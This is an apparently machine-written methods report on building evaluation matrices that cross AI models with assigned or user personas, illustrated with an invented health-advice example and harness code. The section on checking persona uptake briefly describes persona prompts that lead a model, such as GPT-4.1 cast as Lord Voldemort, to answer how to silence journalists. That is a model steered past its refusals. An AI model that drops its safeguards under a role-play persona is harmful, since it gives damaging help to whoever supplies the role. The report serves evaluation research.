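# Running one prompt across many AI models and personas: how to build, normalise and read the comparison

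## What an evaluation matrix is and which questions it can answer

An evaluation matrix is a method for comparing AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An evaluator sends the same prompts to several models, repeats the set under several personas (descriptions of who the model should be, or of who is asking), and scores all the answers by the same rule. The averaged scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each persona. Companies can use the table to pick a model for a product, and researchers can use it to see whether models treat some users differently from others or whether a finding about one model holds for others.

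The design is an old one that statisticians call a factorial experiment, in which the experimenter tests every combination of the factors' levels. Language models complicate it because their answers depend on several settings besides the prompt and can vary even when nothing changes.

### What a request contains

Few evaluators run the largest models on their own machines. Most send a request over the internet to a service that runs the model and returns an answer. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for programmers, lists the parts of a request. The request names a model and carries the user message, here a health question. It can also carry a system prompt, which holds standing instructions such as "You are a health information assistant". The request also has settings, three of which matter a good deal for comparisons.

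Temperature controls how random the wording is. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one; Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average at about 3.5 English characters for the company's Claude models. At each step the model computes a score, zᵢ, for every token i in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula, with T for the temperature:

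P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1 (invented figures), the first is chosen 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. OpenAI's service accepts temperatures from 0 to 2, but some models allow only one value. The Amazon Web Services page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives 1.0 as the only permitted temperature for that Anthropic model.

Reasoning effort sets how much hidden work a model does before its visible answer. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists seven levels, from none to max, and notes that the available levels and the default vary by model. GPT-6.1 Sol defaults to medium, while Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's service defaults to high, so an evaluator who leaves the field blank runs the two models at different settings. Even when the labels are the same, one developer's "medium" may not match another's.

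Hidden reasoning counts towards the token limit on a model's output, so a model can use up the whole limit on reasoning and return no visible answer. This is why OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. An evaluator who counts how many answers advise seeing a doctor could easily score the empty response as a "no".

### Why the same request yields different answers

Chauvin and colleagues distinguish two causes of variation when the same prompt is sent repeatedly. The first is deliberate, since at any temperature above zero each token is chosen partly at random. The second is a side effect of how services run their models. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how it carries out and rounds the arithmetic, which slightly changes the token scores. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes work from the company Thinking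 Machines Lab that identifies changes in batch size, caused by changing server load, as the main reason nearly all hosted models vary in this way. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the token probabilities kept fluctuating around their averages.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't prevent this. The software then always picks the highest-scoring token, but if two tokens nearly tie, a rounding difference can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs at temperature 0, both on its own servers and on other companies' clouds. For temperatures above 0, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the fluctuations hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but matter considerably for those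 between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline questions need the most attention.

Two identical runs can produce different scores. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), which put the same patient messages to several models, compared two identical runs and found that they agreed on its label for recommendations in 88 to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The study treats the remaining 10% or so as a noise floor and advises against interpreting smaller differences between models. That seems right for a single answer but too strict for an average over many messages, because label changes in one direction largely cancel those in the other.

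### Whose model, and whose persona

Two labels in the table, "model" and "persona", can each hide a muddle.

A developer is the organisation that trained a model, and a host is one whose servers run it. Often one company does both, but Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry alongside Anthropic's own service as places to use Claude Fable 5.1. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards requests to more than 60 hosts, by Chauvin and colleagues' count. An endpoint is the address and settings through which a request reaches a hosted model. A row headed "Claude Fable 5.1" records what one endpoint returned on certain days.

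*Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a literature that uses "persona" in two senses. In role-playing, the persona is a role given to the model ("You are a nurse"), which this report calls an assigned persona. In personalisation, it describes the person asking ("I am a nurse"), which this report calls a user persona. Both could reduce the share of answers that advise seeing a doctor, but for different reasons. With an assigned persona, the model may be imitating how nurses talk, while with a user persona it may be adjusting to a reader who has clinical training. An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot gives different people different advice needs the user persona, and results from role-playing prompts won't settle that question.

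### The running example

Suppose a team compares three models, A, B and C, on 100 health questions. This example is invented, including any results given later in the report. The team sends each question to every model under four persona conditions: with no persona, or with a sentence describing the user as a nurse, a 75-year-old who lives alone, or a keen gardener. The outcome is whether the answer advises seeing a doctor.

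A cell is one combination of model, persona and prompt, such as Model B, nurse and question 17. With 3 models, 4 personas and 100 questions, there are 1,200 cells. A run is one repetition of a cell with nothing changed. The team does five runs of each cell, which makes 6,000 answers. Variation among the five runs of a cell is rerun noise. Averaging over questions and runs gives 12 rates, one for each combination of model and persona, each based on 500 answers.

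Each further factor multiplies the number of runs. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which ran classic psychology experiments on language models, crossed two ways of labelling the task with two kinds of subject matter and three persona conditions. That makes 12 combinations for each experiment, each run with 20 random seeds.

### Main effects and an interaction, by hand

Two models and two conditions are enough to show the arithmetic. These are invented rates of advising a doctor:

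| | No persona | User is a nurse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Model B | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 70% | 45% | |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all levels of the others. The main effect of the model is the difference between the row averages, 75 − 40 = 35 percentage points, with Model A higher. The main effect of the persona is the difference between the column averages, 45 − 70 = −25 points, so describing the user as a nurse lowers the rate by 25 points on average.

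Neither model drops by 25 points, though. Model A falls by 10 points and Model B by 40. The interaction is the difference between those changes, 40 − 10 = 30 points. (Some textbooks halve it, so it's worth checking which convention a statistics program uses.) With an interaction this large, the persona's main effect is correct as an average but doesn't describe either model.

Each of the two changes is a persona effect in the sense used in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026), which is the difference from the no-persona baseline when one model receives identical inputs under identical settings. If the nurse condition had used harder questions or a different temperature, the 10 and the 40 would combine the persona's effect with the effect of that difference.

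Real tables can be more lopsided than the invented one. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) audited the mental health advice that models give to clinicians, caregivers and people asking for themselves, and recorded how often the answers recommended a professional. For people asking for themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94.7% of answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 93.7%. For clinicians, Claude's rate was 71 points lower, at 23.5%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's was only 4 points lower, at 89.5%. An evaluator who had tested only people asking for themselves would have called the two models equivalent.

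This is also why changing one factor at a time cannot reveal an interaction. Suppose the evaluator starts from Model A with no persona (80%), switches to Model B (60%), then goes back to Model A and adds the nurse persona (70%). Switching the model lowers the figure by 20 points and adding the persona lowers it by 10, so Model B with the nurse should be at 80 − 20 − 10 = 50%. The true figure is 20%. The 30-point difference is the interaction, and the evaluator can only find it by testing that combination. More runs of the other three would make the prediction more precise but would not correct it. In the full example, one-at-a-time testing would cover 6 of the 12 combinations of model and persona.

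### Fixing the question first

The same small table answers several questions, each by a different subtraction.

To determine which model behaves best by default, only the no-persona column is relevant, and there Model A leads by 20 points rather than the main effect's 35. Whether the higher rate is better depends on the test questions. If they describe symptoms that call for a doctor, 80% is better than 60%, but if half of them concern mild colds, the higher rate may just reflect general caution.

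To find which model changes most with the persona, the evaluator compares the changes within each row. Here, Model B moves four times as far as Model A. With several personas, the evaluator should average the sizes of the changes and ignore their signs. Otherwise, if the nurse persona lowers Model C's rate by 15 points and the 75-year-old persona raises it by 15, the average is zero even though the model reacts to both. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a study of environmental attitudes, ranked three models this way when it assigned them roles, and found Grok 4.1 the most sensitive and GPT 5.2 the least. This ranking doesn't show which model gives better answers.

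Comparing the change within each model shows whether a persona finding holds beyond one model. The changes may agree in direction but differ in size. All sixteen Anthropic and OpenAI models in *Curbside Chatbots* recommended a professional less often to clinicians than to people asking for themselves, but the drop ranged from 4 to 72 points. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found a more consistent effect. Personas made instruction following worse in all eight models evaluated, and the average decline was nearly the same when the study kept only the four models from outside the Qwen family.

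A harder test is whether measurements on one model help to predict another. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one persona attribute at a time, across 57 attributes, and recorded how each model's preference between two answers shifted. They compared seven small open models before and after further training, and measured how much the training strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect. They then used the pattern from one before-and-after pair to predict the changes in another. In 40 of 42 such transfers, the borrowed pattern, rescaled to fit the new pair, predicted worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. The models were small and had to choose between two answers, so the result may not extend to the large hosted models in most matrices. It is still a good reason to measure a persona effect again on each new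 model before relying on it.

Which combination to deploy depends on who will use the system. A hospital choosing a model for its nurses needs only the nurse column, and might well prefer Model B's 20%, because a nurse checking a drug dose gains little from being told to see a doctor. A public website where one visitor in ten is a nurse, and says so, needs a weighted average of each row, which is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 70 = 79% for Model A and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56% for Model B. With assigned personas, the deployer controls both the model and the persona and can choose the best entry in the table.

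*Back in Style* (2026), a study of how faithfully models imitate different kinds of customer, shows how to set this out in advance. It crossed two ways of writing a persona with a range of models and attached a question to each contrast. The main effect of persona format measures how much of the poor imitation comes from a thin description. The main effect of model tests whether newer models, or those that reason more, are easier to steer. The interaction tests whether the richer description improves imitation more in stronger models.

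If evaluators choose which comparison to make only after seeing the results, the largest gap will look impressive even if only noise separates the models, because 12 rates allow 66 pairwise comparisons. They will probably also have spent their money badly. For the default comparison, the invented team could drop its three user descriptions and spread the same 6,000 answers over 400 questions instead of 100. To learn whether the nurse effect holds across models, it could keep the 100 questions and two of the conditions, and test six models instead of three.

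## Choosing personas and controls

Putting "I am a nurse" before a health question tells the model the user's job. It also lengthens the prompt, places a personal remark before the question and suggests that the user thinks the job is relevant. Any of these could change the answer. To trace a difference to the job itself, an evaluator has to write persona sentences that convey little else, and add control conditions that measure the effects of the other changes.

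### Writing the persona

The first choice is whether the persona describes the model ("You are a nurse") or the user ("I am a gardener"). Every condition should use the same type, because comparing one type with the other would mix the model's imitation of a persona with its adaptation to a user.

The next choice is between a single attribute and a fuller profile. A profile looks more like a real user, but you can't tell which part of it changed the answer. The running example contains a small profile, the 75-year-old who lives alone. If the models send this user to a doctor more often, the reason may be the user's age or the lack of help at home. To separate the two, the team would need two more conditions, one with only the age and one with only the living situation. If the team only wants to know how the models treat users like this, one condition is enough.

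Even a single attribute leads a model to add others to the persona, because models have learned stereotypes. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, assigned personas to five open models and had a language model judge rate their answers for traits that were not in the prompts. In Qwen 2.5 32B, every occupation except the economist came across as extroverted. The sad persona was less conscientious than the happy one.

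Spelling out the other attributes doesn't reliably fix this. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this across 477 synthetic settings and reports a "neutrality gap". Models can follow a preference stated in the prompt, but the persona can still sway their choice when the prompt calls for neutrality. So a difference between the nurse and no-persona conditions is the effect of everything the model associates with nurses.

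### Choosing the cue

A persona cue is the way a persona reaches the model. An explicit statement is the easiest cue to write, but most people don't open a question with their age or ethnicity. This information is more likely to reach the model through a name in the account details or through earlier messages.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested whether the choice of cue matters by comparing six: a name in the system prompt or in the user message, an explicit statement in either place, and an earlier conversation written by a real person or by a language model playing one. Each of the ten personas specified only a gender (three options), a racial or ethnic group (four) or an age band (three). Seven models (six open ones from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, plus GPT-4o mini) answered 1,666 questions from four datasets. One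 dataset covers medical, legal, benefits, political and salary questions. The others contain medical claims to judge true or false, personal disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", and requests for help in writing about political issues.

For every persona, the study used five versions of each cue, with different names, sentence templates or conversations, and collected three answers to each prompt. That makes 7 × 1,666 × 6 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 10,495,800 answers with a persona, plus 34,986 without one, for a total of 10,530,786.

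Weeber and colleagues also tried to keep cues from conveying anything unintended. They took names from North Carolina's voter records and generally kept a name only if 90% of the people with it shared the attribute it was meant to signal. When they varied one attribute in the names and conversations, they held the other two constant. They removed notes such as "23F" from the Reddit posts, since a note identifying the writer as a 23-year-old woman would contradict a 60-year-old persona.

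The answers ranked similarly under every cue, but results on whether the models treated groups differently varied sharply with the cue. The rank correlation between the answers under any two cues was 0.91 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical ordering, compared with only 0.68 to 0.88 between models. The study tested for differences between groups in 24 comparisons for each cue (eight tasks times three attributes). The last column of the table shows how much more often the models told users aged 55 and over to seek medical care than users aged 18 to 34.

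| Cue | Comparisons with a significant group difference, of 24 | Age gap in medical advice, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement, user message | 20 | 13.1 |
| Explicit statement, system prompt | 10 | 10.5 |
| Earlier conversation, human | 9 | 0.3 (not significant) |
| Earlier conversation, model-written | 4 | −1.6 |
| Name, user message | 4 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Name, system prompt | 1 | 0.8 (not significant) |

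The paper reports the counts 20, 9 and 1. The other three are counts of the comparisons in its tables with at least one significant pair of groups.

Explicit statements clearly have the largest effects. Weeber and colleagues suggest that models treat such a statement as a request for a tailored answer. If the invented team used "I am 75 years old", it would measure how models respond to users who state their age, and would probably overstate the effect of age for users who don't.

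Human-written conversations are the most realistic of the six cues, but they aren't a gold standard. Another cue produced the same pattern of differences in only two of their nine comparisons. Each persona had only five conversations, and their topics weren't controlled, so some of the nine differences may come from what those particular people talked about.

Answers under different cues can correlate at 0.91 or more and still support different conclusions, because most of the variation comes from the questions. Models say "see a doctor" for chest pain under almost any cue and for a paper cut under almost none. A cue could raise the rate of that advice by ten points on every question without changing the order of the questions.

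A more informative test subtracts the no-persona answer from the persona answer to each question, then correlates the changes. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) did this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. A third of their tasks were questions about whether to seek medical care, and the demographic cues were names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements. The changes depended more on how a prompt conveyed race than on which race it conveyed. For the same racial group, they correlated at about 0.66 between types of cue, while under the same cue, the changes for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98.

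An audit with only one cue can also get the direction of a difference wrong. Tonneau and colleagues found that this would happen in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, taking the majority of cues as the reference. This is partly because cues also change other features of the prompt. Conversations raised its reading level and dialect lowered it, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. They advise using several cues that real users would produce, and reporting the result for each one along with the range.

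Where to put the persona is harder to settle. In the table above, the explicit statement has more effect in the user message, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to its later position in the prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite for six commercial models given information on 50 demographic groups. All six models described people with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with model size. The studies used different models and tasks, so neither result is a safe guide to a new matrix. It makes more sense to put the persona where the product would put the same information. That is the system prompt if the app stores a user profile and passes it to the model without showing the user, and the user message if users volunteer the information.

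### Controls and what they remove

The no-persona condition is the baseline for every other condition, but comparing a persona with it alone can't show which feature of the persona sentence caused a difference, because the baseline lacks all of them. It also isn't neutral. When Tonneau and colleagues asked models to guess the user's race from a prompt with no cue, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 answered "White" nearly every time, while GPT-5.2 defaulted to "unknown". A persona may show little effect simply because it matches the model's default guess.

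Paraphrases of a neutral persona can serve as a control, showing how much answers change when only the wording of a role changes. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) tested 162 personas, from dentist to Fidel Castro, on seven models and five datasets. Its control personas were "helpful assistant" and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4, such as "useful helper" and "dependable underling". These 30 mostly scored close to the no-persona baseline, while scores for the other 162 varied more in every model. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 38.56 points higher as an "asexual person" than as a "person with fascism ideology".

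That figure is the distance between the best and worst of 162 personas, and the extremes of 162 scores lie further apart than the extremes of 30 even if only noise separates them. Comparing standard deviations, or equal numbers of personas, is fairer. The models are also old, and four of the seven had no system prompt, so their personas went into the user message.

When GPT-3.5 rated tweets for racism, it gave higher ratings with the paraphrased helpful-assistant personas than with no persona, so simply having a role changed its answers. Without the paraphrases, an evaluator using only a no-persona baseline would have attributed that shift to whichever persona was under test.

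An irrelevant attribute goes a step further. It keeps the form of a personal description and supplies a real fact, but one that shouldn't matter to the task. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, used twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favourite colours, with nine open models and 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They scored robustness by the worst case:

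R = minₚ (accuracy with persona p − accuracy with no persona)

Here p stands for each name or each colour in turn. Irrelevant details had a significant effect in 14 to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The largest drops were almost 30 points, and bigger models did no better.

The 30 points are a worst case over personas, models and tasks, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a typical favourite colour. In a regression over all the tasks, the average loss was a few points at most. Taking a minimum also exaggerates noise. If twelve names had no effect, but each estimate scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points (invented figures), the lowest of the twelve would average about −3.3. For a matrix, the mean and spread of several irrelevant personas are more useful than the worst one.

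The evaluator can subtract the effect of such a control from the effect of the persona being studied. In the invented two-by-two table, the nurse persona lowered Model B's rate of advising the user to see a doctor by 40 points. If an irrelevant persona lowered it by 6 points (also invented), then 34 of the 40 points are due to the user being a nurse, and any remark the user made about themselves would probably have produced the other 6.

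A persona's length has little effect when it is a four-word sentence but matters a lot when it runs to a page. The usual control is a text of the same length without the persona's content. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B biographical facts about a persona, then replaced them with neutral facts about topics such as Antarctica. The biographical facts moved the study's main measure by 0.88, and two sets of neutral facts moved it by 0.33 and 0.36. Neutral text of the same kind and length therefore produced more than a third of the apparent persona effect.

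Good filler is hard to find. *PsyAgent* (2026) filled the persona's slots with material that didn't fit it, which kept the average prompt length nearly the same (513.92 tokens against 514.27). The full profile still did better, so prompt length can't explain its advantage. But the mismatched material may have contradicted the rest of the prompt and made the control perform worse.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) instead shrank the persona from a full description of a beginner to one to three words added to a coding request, as in "Write a simple function". GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B was 3% on the original prompts, 6% on neutral paraphrases, 16% with the extra words and 77% with the full persona. Most of the prompts with extra words were shorter than the paraphrases, so length can't explain the rise from 6% to 16%. The cause of the jump to 77% is less clear, because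 the full persona also added constraints and asked for a particular style.

If the cue is an earlier conversation, the control has to be a conversation too. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes how to build one by replacing each of the model's earlier answers with a neutral text, repeated until it has as many words as the original. The study counted words separated by spaces instead of tokens. This suits a matrix because models divide text into tokens differently, so a control matched to one model's token count would be slightly the wrong length for another.

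A persona can change the length of the answer as well as the prompt. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* found that personas made answers longer, and that some of their benefits shrank when the analysis kept only pairs of answers of similar length. Answer length is a mediator here, meaning a step on the path from the persona to the outcome. If the nurse persona leads to shorter answers, and shorter answers leave out the advice to see a doctor, then adjusting for length would remove part of the effect that the team set out to measure.

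### Checking that the model took on the persona

Controls guard against overestimating the persona's effect, but it is just as easy to mistake a small effect for robustness. If a model refuses a persona, ignores it or accepts it in name only, its answers will stay close to the baseline. A robust model takes the persona into account and still gives the same advice.

*Personascope*, a test suite that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, scores persona-adoption depth and value drift separately. It gives a model 30 test items under an assigned persona and has GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Persona-adoption depth measures how firmly the model speaks as the persona, including when the user asks it to step out of character. Value drift measures how far the persona changes what the model does, mainly its refusals of harmful requests and its answers to moral questions.

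With personas in the system prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a depth of 0.35 and Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.96. Claude mostly carried on as its usual self and rarely refused outright. Because it for the most part never took on the Voldemort role, a matrix that recorded only behaviour would show it barely changing under that persona, and a reader might wrongly conclude that villainous values had failed to corrupt it.

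The two scores can also differ in the other direction, with a model adopting an identity but not the behaviour that goes with it. After reading some biographical examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Lord Voldemort but declined to explain how a leader could silence journalists. With a system prompt, it introduced itself similarly but answered the question. Asking "Who are you?" is therefore a poor check on its own. Changed behaviour without adoption of the identity never appeared in the data.

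These scores are rough because most configurations had only eight samples per item and phrasing strongly affected the results. One item fell from 0.80 to 0.00 when the experimenters replaced a leading question with an open one. Value drift also counts only movement towards harm, so it would not show that a persona had made a model more cautious about health.

A check also has to use the real task. Reusens and colleagues measured consistency with normalised entropy, which shows how evenly a judge's labels are spread:

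H = −Σₓ P(x) log P(x) / log n

P(x) is the share of answers with label x, and n is the number of possible labels. If all the answers from a "happy" persona read as happy, H is 0. If half read as happy and half as sad, H is 1, and with a 90–10 split it is about 0.47. A persona that always comes out as its opposite also scores 0, so the evaluator needs to check the labels too.

Personas were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts. In chat, the models were not statistically significantly more consistent in expressing the traits in their persona than traits nobody had assigned. A question about music gives a model little opportunity to express a politically right-wing persona. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* reports that models talking to one another produced text typical of the opposite persona. A persona that a model expresses consistently in a questionnaire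 may hardly influence its health advice.

Refusals need a separate count, since they can depend on trivial differences in a persona's wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that Gemma 7B refused 28.73% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african-american person". If an evaluator scores refusals as "does not advise a doctor", a persona that triggers more refusals will seem to have changed the advice. Dropping refusals does not fix this, because the remaining questions may be easier.

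With a user persona, the model isn't playing a role, so the check should instead test whether it detected who was asking. Tonneau and colleagues had each model identify the user's race from the prompts used in the main experiment. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, GPT-5.2 answered correctly 99.3% of the time. That fell to between 8.6% and 35.6% with names, depending on the list, and to below 2% with earlier conversations. The near-absence of a racial gap under those two cues is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats people whose race it can identify.

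The check isn't conclusive, because a cue can change answers through its language alone. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet its advice differed more between dialects than any other model's.

Differences in uptake can mislead a comparison. Suppose that Model A registers a persona in every run and its rate of advising users to see a doctor falls by 10 points, while Model C registers it in a quarter of runs and its rate falls by 40 points in those runs (invented figures). If Model C behaves as usual in the remaining runs, its average drop is 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, the same as Model A's. The models are equal for a company that will deploy them with exactly this cue, but a researcher studying how they respond to nurses would miss a large difference that a clearer cue would expose. The evaluator should report uptake next to the effect, but be wary of dividing the effect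 by uptake, since the OLMo 2 results show that runs without uptake may still differ from the baseline.

### The four conditions written out

The invented team wants to know how models treat people who say who they are, so each user message begins with a sentence explicitly stating the persona, followed by the question. The system prompt is always "You are a health information assistant".

| Condition | Text before the question |
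|---|---|
| No persona | None |
| Nurse | I am a nurse. |
| 75-year-old living alone | I am 75 years old and I live alone. |
| Gardener | I am a keen gardener. |

Each sentence states a fact and contains no request. The gardener sentence is the irrelevant-attribute control. It is five words long, between the other two in length.

Whether gardening is irrelevant depends on the questions. It matters for a puncture wound, because of tetanus, and perhaps for back pain. A question about pregnancy would clash with the 75-year-old. The team should check all 100 questions against all three sentences and replace any unsuitable question in every condition. In a sample of runs, it should also ask the model what information it has about the user. This question should come after the model's answer so that it can't affect it.

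The team's first draft of the nurse condition was worse. It read, "I'm an intensive care nurse on a night shift, so keep it brief and skip the usual disclaimers." Advice to see a doctor is one of the usual disclaimers, so a model that obeyed would leave out the advice the team is counting. It would show a large "nurse effect" even if the job had no influence on its answer. The request for brevity would also remove the advice from some answers, and the night shift hints that the user is in a hurry.

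"I am a nurse" removes all of that. If the team thinks real nurses do write like the first draft, it can test the request separately by running four versions of the prompt: one with neither sentence, one with "I am a nurse", one with "Keep it brief and skip the usual disclaimers", and one with both.

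## Building the harness that runs the matrix

The harness is the software that sends the prompts, records the answers and scores them. The basic loop is short, and existing tools already do much of this. But a harness can run without errors and still produce a table in which the models differ only because of how it ran them. The parts that need the most care are the order of the requests, the handling of failures and the log.

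### The loop

This is the whole procedure for the invented team:

```
for run in 1 to 5:
    for question in shuffle(questions):              # 100
        wait until fewer than 10 questions are unfinished
        for model, persona in shuffle(all pairs):    # 3 × 4 = 12
            wait for a free slot at the model's host
            start in the background:
                try up to 6 times:
                    reply = send(model, persona, question)
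                    log the request, reply, times and any error
                    if a reply arrived: stop         # even a refusal
                    pause, twice as long each time

when all the answers are in the log:
    for answer in shuffle(answers):
        for judge in judges:
            log the judge's full output and score
```

Each pass through the outer loop runs every cell once and produces 1,200 answers. Within a pass, each question goes to all 12 combinations of model and persona at about the same time, so if the network fails for ten minutes, every combination loses roughly the same questions. If the money runs out after three passes, the team still has a complete matrix, with three runs per cell.

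Shuffling all 6,000 requests into one list would work nearly as well if every host were equally fast, but hosts set different rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. Model A could finish by noon while Model C is still running at midnight. Allowing only ten unfinished questions at a time stops any host from getting far ahead, but it slows the whole run to the speed of the slowest host.

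The harness stops retrying as soon as any reply arrives, including a refusal or an answer that breaks off halfway. Retrying until it got a proper answer would filter refusals and incomplete answers out of the results. Scoring happens at the end because people often change a scoring rule once they have read some answers, and they can then apply the new rule to the log without paying for new answers.

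### What Inspect, Inspect Flow and promptfoo provide

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An Inspect task combines a set of questions, the steps for getting an answer and a scoring rule. An "eval set" runs a list of tasks on a list of models. Each run is an "epoch" in Inspect, so the team would ask for five epochs. According to UK AISI's *Eval Sets*, repeating the command after an interruption resumes the unfinished work. The user can also add models or epochs to an existing set.

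Inspect has no dedicated persona setting. The closest example in UK AISI's *Tasks* is a task that takes its system prompt as a parameter, which suits an assigned persona. The invented team's personas belong in the user message, so the team could either write a task that puts the persona sentence before each question, or list all 400 persona-question pairs in the dataset and let Inspect shuffle them. The second option requires an ID for each pair, because otherwise Inspect can't match finished answers to the shuffled list when it resumes a run.

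UK AISI's *Using Models* describes a `--model-spec` option that takes one specification per model, so the models can have different settings. A setting typed separately on the command line overrides the same setting in every specification, so a stray `--reasoning-effort medium` would replace the reasoning effort chosen for each model. An eval set rejects two specifications that differ only in the host's address, so comparing one model at two hosts requires the plain `inspect eval` command.

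Inspect Flow, a companion package, generates the combinations. One example in Meridian Labs' *Matrixing* takes a list of three system messages (for a helpful assistant, a creative writer and a technical expert) and turns it into three versions of a task. Those are assigned personas. The invented team would vary an argument of its own task instead:

```
tasks_matrix(
    task="health_questions",
    args=[{"persona": "none"}, {"persona": "nurse"},
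          {"persona": "age_75_alone"}, {"persona": "gardener"}],
    model=["model-a", "model-b", "model-c"],
)
```

This makes 12 tasks, which Flow passes to Inspect as an eval set. By default, an eval set runs at most ten tasks at once (or one per model, if there are more than ten models), so two of the 12 would start late unless the team raised the limit. Flow's `--dry-run` option counts the evaluations before any of them start. Meridian Labs advises using it every time, and gives the example of 3 tasks, 4 models, 5 temperatures and 3 ways of answering, which multiply to 180 evaluations.

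Promptfoo reads the matrix from a configuration file that lists prompts, providers (its word for models with their settings) and tests. According to Promptfoo's *Configuration*, when the variables in a test hold lists, the program runs every combination of their values:

```
prompts: [health_prompt.json]
providers: [model-a, model-b, model-c]
tests:
  - vars:
      persona: ["", "I am a nurse.",
                "I am 75 years old and I live alone.",
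                "I am a keen gardener."]
      question: ["Question 1", "Question 2", ...]
evaluateOptions:
  repeat: 5
  cache: false
```

The prompt file holds the system prompt and a user message that joins the two variables. Promptfoo also lets the user assign different prompts to different models, as its *GPT vs Claude vs Gemini* shows. That helps when tuning a product, but in a matrix it would mix the prompt's effect with the model's.

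The last two lines of the file matter because the defaults don't suit a matrix. The table below compares the defaults in Promptfoo's *Reference* and related pages with those in UK AISI's *inspect eval*.

| Default | Inspect | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per cell | 1 | 1 |
| Reuse of saved answers | Off (one week if switched on) | On (14 days) |
| Requests open at once | Up to 100 per model | 4 |
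| Retries of a failed request | Unlimited | Up to 3 |

All three tools form the combinations, but the user has to choose the control conditions, a sensible order, comparable settings and the language model that acts as judge. If an Inspect user leaves the grader role empty, each model grades its own answers. Inspect can also use three graders and settle each score by majority vote. A team that wants to study disagreement between judges should make sure the log keeps their separate verdicts.

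### Counting and pricing the requests

With three judges scoring each of the 6,000 answers, the running example also needs 18,000 judgements, so three quarters of its 24,000 requests go to judges. For either kind of request, the cost is

cost = requests × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / 1,000,000

where the prices are for a million tokens. Suppose that every model and judge charges $3 for input and $15 for output. These prices are invented, as are the token counts below.

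| | Requests | Input tokens each | Output tokens each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 6,000 | 60 | 900 | $82.08 |
| Judgements | 18,000 | 1,000 | 150 | $94.50 |

A judge call uses far more input than output. Its 1,000 input tokens cover the scoring instructions (about 500), the question and the visible answer. The 900 output tokens of an answer include 500 for hidden reasoning, the figure most likely to be wrong. If hidden reasoning took 5,000 tokens instead, the answers would cost about $487. A pilot with ten questions and one run per cell takes only 120 answers and replaces these estimates with measured token counts. The team can then use each host's current price list to work out the cost of each model separately.

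Inspect can track spending if the user supplies a file of prices. It can also enforce a dollar limit, but the limit applies to each sample (one run of one question), so it won't stop the whole matrix from going over budget.

Two discounts especially suit the judging. With prompt caching, a host stores its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it for later requests that begin the same way. UK AISI's *Caching* reports that Anthropic charges roughly 25% more than usual to store input and 90% less to reuse it. In the example, the scoring instructions alone account for 9 million input tokens, or $27. Reuse would cut that to about $3 if the host caches passages that short. Many hosts also offer a batch service, which charges less per token but takes longer. The delay is fine for judging saved answers, but if the team also generated the answers in batches, it would lose control over when each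 model runs.

### Cutting the matrix without breaking it

If the budget is short, the extra judges should be the first thing cut. One judge could score all 6,000 answers while the other two score a random 1,000 of them, which would still show how often the judges disagree. That reduces the number of judgements from 18,000 to 8,000 and their cost from $94.50 to $42.

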